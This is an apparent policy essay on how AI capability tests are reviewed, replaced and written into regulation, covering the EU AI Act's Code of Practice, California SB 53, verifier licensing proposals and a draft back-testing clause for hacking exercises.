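As of the end of 2026, three groups re-examine AI tests. Developers audit and replace their own, as OpenAI did. Outside evaluators such as METR revise the tests they maintain, and independent analysts sometimes check the results. National AI institutes run joint exercises, through which they have found faulty tasks and malfunctioning tools.

None of these arrangements requires anyone to revalidate a test. METR chose to revise its tasks. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro because it doubted the scores, and Scale AI didn't have to respond. Anthropic's policy does commit it to a yearly review by an outside party, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic ran and reported every test it promised without checking whether any of those tests were still valid.

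Toxicologists also have no routine check of their tests, but they can propose deleting one through the OECD. Someone who finds that a third of an AI test is broken can only write to its maintainers, publish a blog post, or hope that a large developer notices.

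## Writing tests into company policies and law so that they can be changed

The wording of a policy or law affects how easily anyone can replace an AI test later. A rule can name a test and a score, set criteria that any test must meet, or require a process and let the developer choose the tests.

| Wording | Example | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a test and a score | "The model must score below 30% on this test" | Everyone knows in advance what counts, and results are comparable | The test saturates or its answers leak, but the rule still requires it |
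| Set criteria | "Tests must be repeatable and must predict the outcome" | Developers can replace a test without an amendment | Someone has to judge whether a test meets the criteria |
| Require a process | "Developers must use state-of-the-art tests" | The duty grows stricter as the science improves | Developers may choose tests that suit them |

### Fixed numbers

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, put a named score in its policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a comparison of company policies, lists the version of August 20, 2025. Under that version, xAI would accept a model for release if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a public benchmark. MASK measures honesty, not a dangerous capability, but the rule shows how this wording works. Anyone could run the benchmark and check the result. However, a company can train its models to do well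 on a public benchmark, and xAI could change the threshold whenever it wished.

The European Union's AI Act also sets a fixed threshold, but for computing power instead of test performance. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings the strictest duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the safety rules for these models assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow them. In a statement at the start of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of those rules, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. Developers can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can update the number, but officials first have to notice that it is out of date.

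When a law names a test, the public has to be told what the test is, which can ruin it. Esposito and Zhang argue that publishing a test's procedures makes it more trustworthy, but that publishing its questions lets developers prepare for them. They recommend secret pools of questions that an independent body keeps replacing. A law could then name the body and its procedures without including the questions.

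Someone would have to pay for the new questions. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a private test producer receives only a share of the benefit that a better test brings to society. It stops investing when its share of the benefit from another dollar falls to one dollar. If its share is 20%, it turns down every improvement worth less than $5 to society per dollar spent. Esposito and Zhang therefore want public or partly public funding.

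### Criteria and process in the EU Code

Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They can also use "other appropriate methods", as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Code is therefore a regulatory default, much like an OECD test guideline. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the Code's safety chapter may also influence what other countries expect.

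The drafters considered using more numbers. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included preliminary performance indicators, some of them quantitative. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped them and strengthened the reporting duties instead. The final chapter names no particular test. It requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" and three qualities in each full evaluation:

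| Quality | Meaning | Ways to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is accurate within the test | Large enough samples, repeated runs under varied conditions, keeping test data out of training, agreement between graders |
| External validity | The result can stand in for how the model behaves outside the test | Describing the test environment, how it differs from the real world, and how varied it is |
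| Reproducibility | Others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions | Repeats by independent parties, or giving the AI Office the data and code |

The examples for internal validity would catch many of the faults that evaluators have found in AI tests. The examples for external validity are much weaker, because a developer could meet them by describing the test environment in detail, without comparing the test's predictions with an outcome. The list is not exhaustive, so the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, could ask for this comparison (a back-test), but the text doesn't explicitly require it.

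Another passage gives developers some reason to run back-tests anyway. When deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable, the developers must add a safety margin that allows for uncertainty, including the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company whose earlier tests had missed dangerous abilities should therefore leave a wider margin.

"State of the art" is less demanding than it sounds. The safety chapter defines it as research and technology that goes beyond best practice, and best practice as what the providers of these models accept as best. If every provider relied on the same weak test, a regulator could demand a better one only if somebody had already developed it.

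The Code may also have a loophole when tests are saturated. A developer can skip some duties, including outside evaluation, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. One condition is that the new model scores at most negligibly higher on quick benchmarks. If both models score near 100%, the new one would meet that condition even if it were far more capable. The Code requires these benchmarks to be state of the art and also covers other known differences between the models. This should prevent the worst cases, but a regulator should check how much room for improvement each benchmark leaves.

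#### When the Code requires a fresh look

The Code's rules on updates are stronger than its rules on prediction. Before release, a developer sends the AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The report must identify foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The developer must update the report if it has reason to think the explanation has been seriously weakened, for example because one of those conditions or a serious incident has occurred, or because new developments "materially undermine the external validity" of its tests. If a developer had relied on SWE-bench Verified, the discovery that models could reproduce its answers would probably have been such a development.

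The developer also updates the report for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model's abilities haven't changed or if it will release a more capable model within a month. The developer reviews its whole safety framework at least every 12 months and records each change and the reason for it. METR (2025) published an example company framework that follows these rules, with triggers for reassessment and a log of changes.

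The Code can also keep developers considering a subject after they lose interest in it. It lists self-replication among the possible sources of a loss of human control, so a company that follows the Code has to consider self-replication even if its own policy no longer has a threshold for it.

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models on August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later. The office can also run its own tests and ask for corrective measures.

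Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the office has to enforce concepts that developers still partly define for themselves. Developers decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, but no one requires them to disclose that they made these decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without telling developers what to choose. This would show regulators what to ask about, though they would still need expertise to judge the answers.

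### American laws and international standards

California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). It requires large developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework. The official summary on Plural Policy, a site that tracks legislation, states that the framework must describe the company's approach to matters such as "incorporating national standards". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that these duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must update the framework every year, or when they make a "material modification" to it.

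Under this law, the developer chooses its tests and can change them. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The state can punish a company for ignoring its own framework, but this does little to fix a framework that relies on a bad test. By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must begin a yearly review of how the law defines the models and developers it applies to, but the review doesn't cover the tests.

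New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It also requires large developers to publish their safety plans and mostly lets them choose which tests to run.

The federal government's approach is harder to assess. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to the legal publication Lawfare. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell which tests the government uses, when it reviews them or who may change them.

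Other American laws regulate the people who do the testing. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, list several:

- Illinois will require large developers to undergo a yearly outside audit from 2028.
- California's SB 813 lets the state approve independent verifiers that show "expertise, independence, and documented methods", but no developer has to use one.
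- Connecticut is running a pilot in which a company that passes verification can use the result as evidence in a civil lawsuit.
- A bill in Ohio would let the state withdraw a verifier's licence if its methods become obsolete.

The Ohio bill is unusual because it would allow action against a tester for using an outdated method. Connecticut's pilot could instead keep outdated tests in use. Companies reportedly kept running the LD50 test partly to protect themselves in court, and an approved AI test could become hard to drop for the same reason.

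International standards so far contain little about particular tests. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has one standard on assessing the impact of AI systems and another for bodies that audit how companies manage AI. Following these standards can make an evaluator's work more orderly, but it doesn't establish that a hacking test predicts attacks. In the United States, a bill called the FRONTIER AI Act would ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to develop evaluation standards.

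| Text | What it requires of tests | Review | Who can change the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety chapter | State of the art, valid and reproducible | Every 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions, and sooner if a test's validity is in doubt | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision |
| California SB 53 | The developer describes its own approach | Yearly, or when the framework changes materially | The developer |
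| US voluntary framework | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| ISO standards | Mostly rules for organisations | At least every 5 years | ISO's national members |

At the pace METR reported in November 2026, the length of software tasks that models can complete would grow about 100,000-fold in five years. That pace is unlikely to last five years, but even a much slower one would make a five-year review useless for a particular test. General criteria can reasonably be reviewed less often than particular tests. The EU safety chapter's drafters suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency changes only in rare cases, so that developers could plan.

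### Whether to standardise now

The case for common tests is that without them, a regulator can't tell which of two developers' models is more dangerous, and each developer can choose the test that makes its model look safest. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) pointed out that EU law already required evaluations when no standards existed to ensure their quality. They proposed requiring internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability.

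Common tests would also let evaluators share costs. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that running one large set of benchmarks on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones. The $38,000 doesn't include fees that two developers waived.

Governments can agree on how to test without all using the same test. This could help them avoid repeating the history of the LD50 test, which they agreed on and then spent decades getting rid of. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects good practice for designing, running and documenting benchmarks and uplift trials, and an evaluator could apply such advice to a test that doesn't exist yet.

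People who think the science is too immature to codify can also cite Weidinger and colleagues, who write that for many questions about safety "there are simply no valid, reliable evaluations available yet". What needs to be measured may also change. Early road-safety efforts focused on drivers' mistakes. Later efforts focused on how well cars protect their occupants in a crash, and European rules then added the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. A law that permanently defined road safety as good driving would have left out much of what later saved lives.

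The same history weakens the case for waiting, because the United States didn't wait for a final definition of a safe car. Congress passed a vehicle safety law in 1966 that led to a national testing agency, and regulators improved the standards as they learned more. The agency later estimated that safer vehicles had saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. Weidinger and colleagues want AI institutions to learn similarly, by comparing test results from before release with what happens afterwards. They cite the US system for reporting vaccine side effects, which helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination and led to different dosage advice for boys aged 12 to 17.

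*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that because the science of testing is immature, developers should have to prove more, by publishing and justifying the assumptions behind their tests. A developer that uses tests to argue that a model is safe assumes at least three things: that it has thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, that a model which fails the test task can't do the dangerous one, and that it has brought out the model's full ability. Forecasts about future models also rest on the assumptions behind early-warning tests. Outside experts would review the justifications for all these assumptions, and development would have to stop if the justifications were inadequate.

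Barnett and Thiergart believe that developers can't currently justify several of these assumptions for AI systems that act on their own. If so, regulators who applied the proposed rule strictly would have to halt work on the most advanced models. Whether that is a flaw in the proposal depends on how dangerous those models are, which the tests were supposed to establish. A regulator could still require developers to declare their assumptions without imposing an automatic halt, and require stronger safeguards wherever an important assumption lacked support. It is reasonable to expect a company that cites a test as evidence of safety to explain why the test is relevant.

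Provisional standards with expiry dates are a compromise that gives regulators something to compare now and limits how long a mistake can last. An expiry date would also force the routine review that toxicology's established tests never had. But a legislature under pressure might let a standard expire without replacing it, or officials might renew it every time without looking at the evidence.

Both problems are manageable if developers face a stricter duty when a test expires, instead of no duty, and if renewing a test requires new data. It is probably best to put the criteria in the law and the approved tests in a separate list, each with its own expiry date. Developers would get comparable tests, and a regulator could remove one without asking the legislature to amend the law.

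### Verifiers that have to defend their methods

In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed requiring independent verifiers to show that their methods are valid before a government approves them. A verifier would need evidence of what its method can assess, under which conditions and with what limitations. Widespread use of the method wouldn't be enough. This would prevent tests from becoming standard through precedent, as many did in toxicology.

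Nuclear licensing provides a precedent. Engineers use computer models to predict how a reactor would behave in a serious accident, because causing one deliberately would be too dangerous. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission covers how to assess whether those models are valid, partly by comparing their predictions with experimental data. Kalkar and colleagues also cite US guidance that drug companies should show their laboratory methods suit their purpose, and NIST's reviews of the scientific basis of forensic methods.

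The comparison with nuclear power is useful because AI evaluators can't observe the worst outcomes either. A laboratory trial with a harmless virus plays a similar role to an experiment on part of a reactor. But the physics of a reactor doesn't change, so an AI verifier would have to repeat its comparisons much more often.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that research institutions run validation studies and a standards body set minimum requirements. Verifiers would justify their choice of method for each question, and an oversight body would check the justification by inspecting their work. Companies would pay into a common fund but wouldn't choose their evaluators. A company that can choose may pick a lenient evaluator, as banks did with the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

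Many of these bodies don't exist yet. Kalkar and colleagues therefore recommend approving verifiers at first on what an overseer can check now, such as expertise and record-keeping, and requiring validated methods as they become available. The first stage could become permanent, since an approved verifier with good records could keep using a poor test for years. A deadline for each method would reduce that risk. Two of the group also run a project that supplies evaluation methods, so they have some stake in how governments respond.

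Two of their smaller proposals would be easy to adopt immediately. A verifier would have to disclose when no reliable method exists for answering a question. It could also give "insufficient evidence" as its finding, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding information.

### A draft clause for one test

The clause below covers the hacking exercises from the earlier back-test example. A regulator uses them to decide which models can skip the more expensive simulation of a company network. The figures are illustrative, and a regulator would adjust them according to how much harm each kind of error would cause.

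1. A developer may use the exercises to support one claim: that a model which solves fewer than 30% of them could not break into the simulated network, without human help, in ten attempts. It may not cite the score as evidence about other kinds of attack.
2. Before developers rely on the exercises, an evaluator with no financial interest in the result runs both tests on at least 60 models from at least four developers. The evaluator puts equal effort into elicitation on both tests, uses separate graders, and publishes the counts of correct and incorrect results.
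3. The exercises must flag every one of at least 17 models that can complete the break-in, or all but one of at least 26. They must also clear at least 60% of the models that can't complete it.
4. The regulator chooses one in five cleared models at random, and their developers run the simulation anyway.
5. The regulator suspends the exercises and orders a new back-test if a cleared model completes the break-in, if more than 5% of the exercises turn out to be faulty or to have leaked, if new tools raise an old model's score by ten percentage points, or if it estimates that more than one in eight new models can complete the break-in.
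6. Approval expires six months after the back-test. The regulator may renew it only after another back-test, in which at least a third of the models are new.
7. While the exercises lack approval, developers run the simulation on every new model. A developer that doesn't must treat its model as able to complete the break-in and apply the matching safeguards.
8. Anyone may report a fault to the organisation that maintains the exercises, which must reply publicly within 20 working days. The regulator may approve replacement exercises without a change in the law if they meet paragraphs 2 and 3.

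With the numbers in paragraph 3, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is 80%. The exercises in the earlier example would fail because they flagged only 9 of 12 capable models. The clause allows many more false alarms than misses because a false alarm only means the developer has to run the simulation.

The limit of one in eight in paragraph 5 keeps wrong clearances rare. If sensitivity is 80%, specificity is 60% and 125 of 1,000 new models can complete the break-in, the exercises will clear 25 of those 125 and 525 of the other 875, so about 4.5% of the clearances will be wrong. If half of the new models could complete it, 25% of the clearances would be wrong, and developers might as well run the simulation on every model.

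Without the random checks in paragraph 4, developers would never run the simulation on a model that the exercises had cleared, so the regulator would rarely discover a miss. The checks cost money, but they also supply data for the next back-test.

Under paragraph 7, developers lose the cheaper test unless someone shows that it still works, so they have a reason to help pay for new evidence.

The clause doesn't establish that the simulation predicts real attacks, which would need separate evidence. Evaluators may also struggle to find 17 capable models to test, since developers withdraw old ones. The difficulty is greater in biology, because the only large laboratory trial found no clear effect from AI and nobody has a group of models known to help novices make a virus. No biology question set could meet a version of paragraph 3 today, so the fallback would apply from the start and developers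 would have to keep their safeguards in place.
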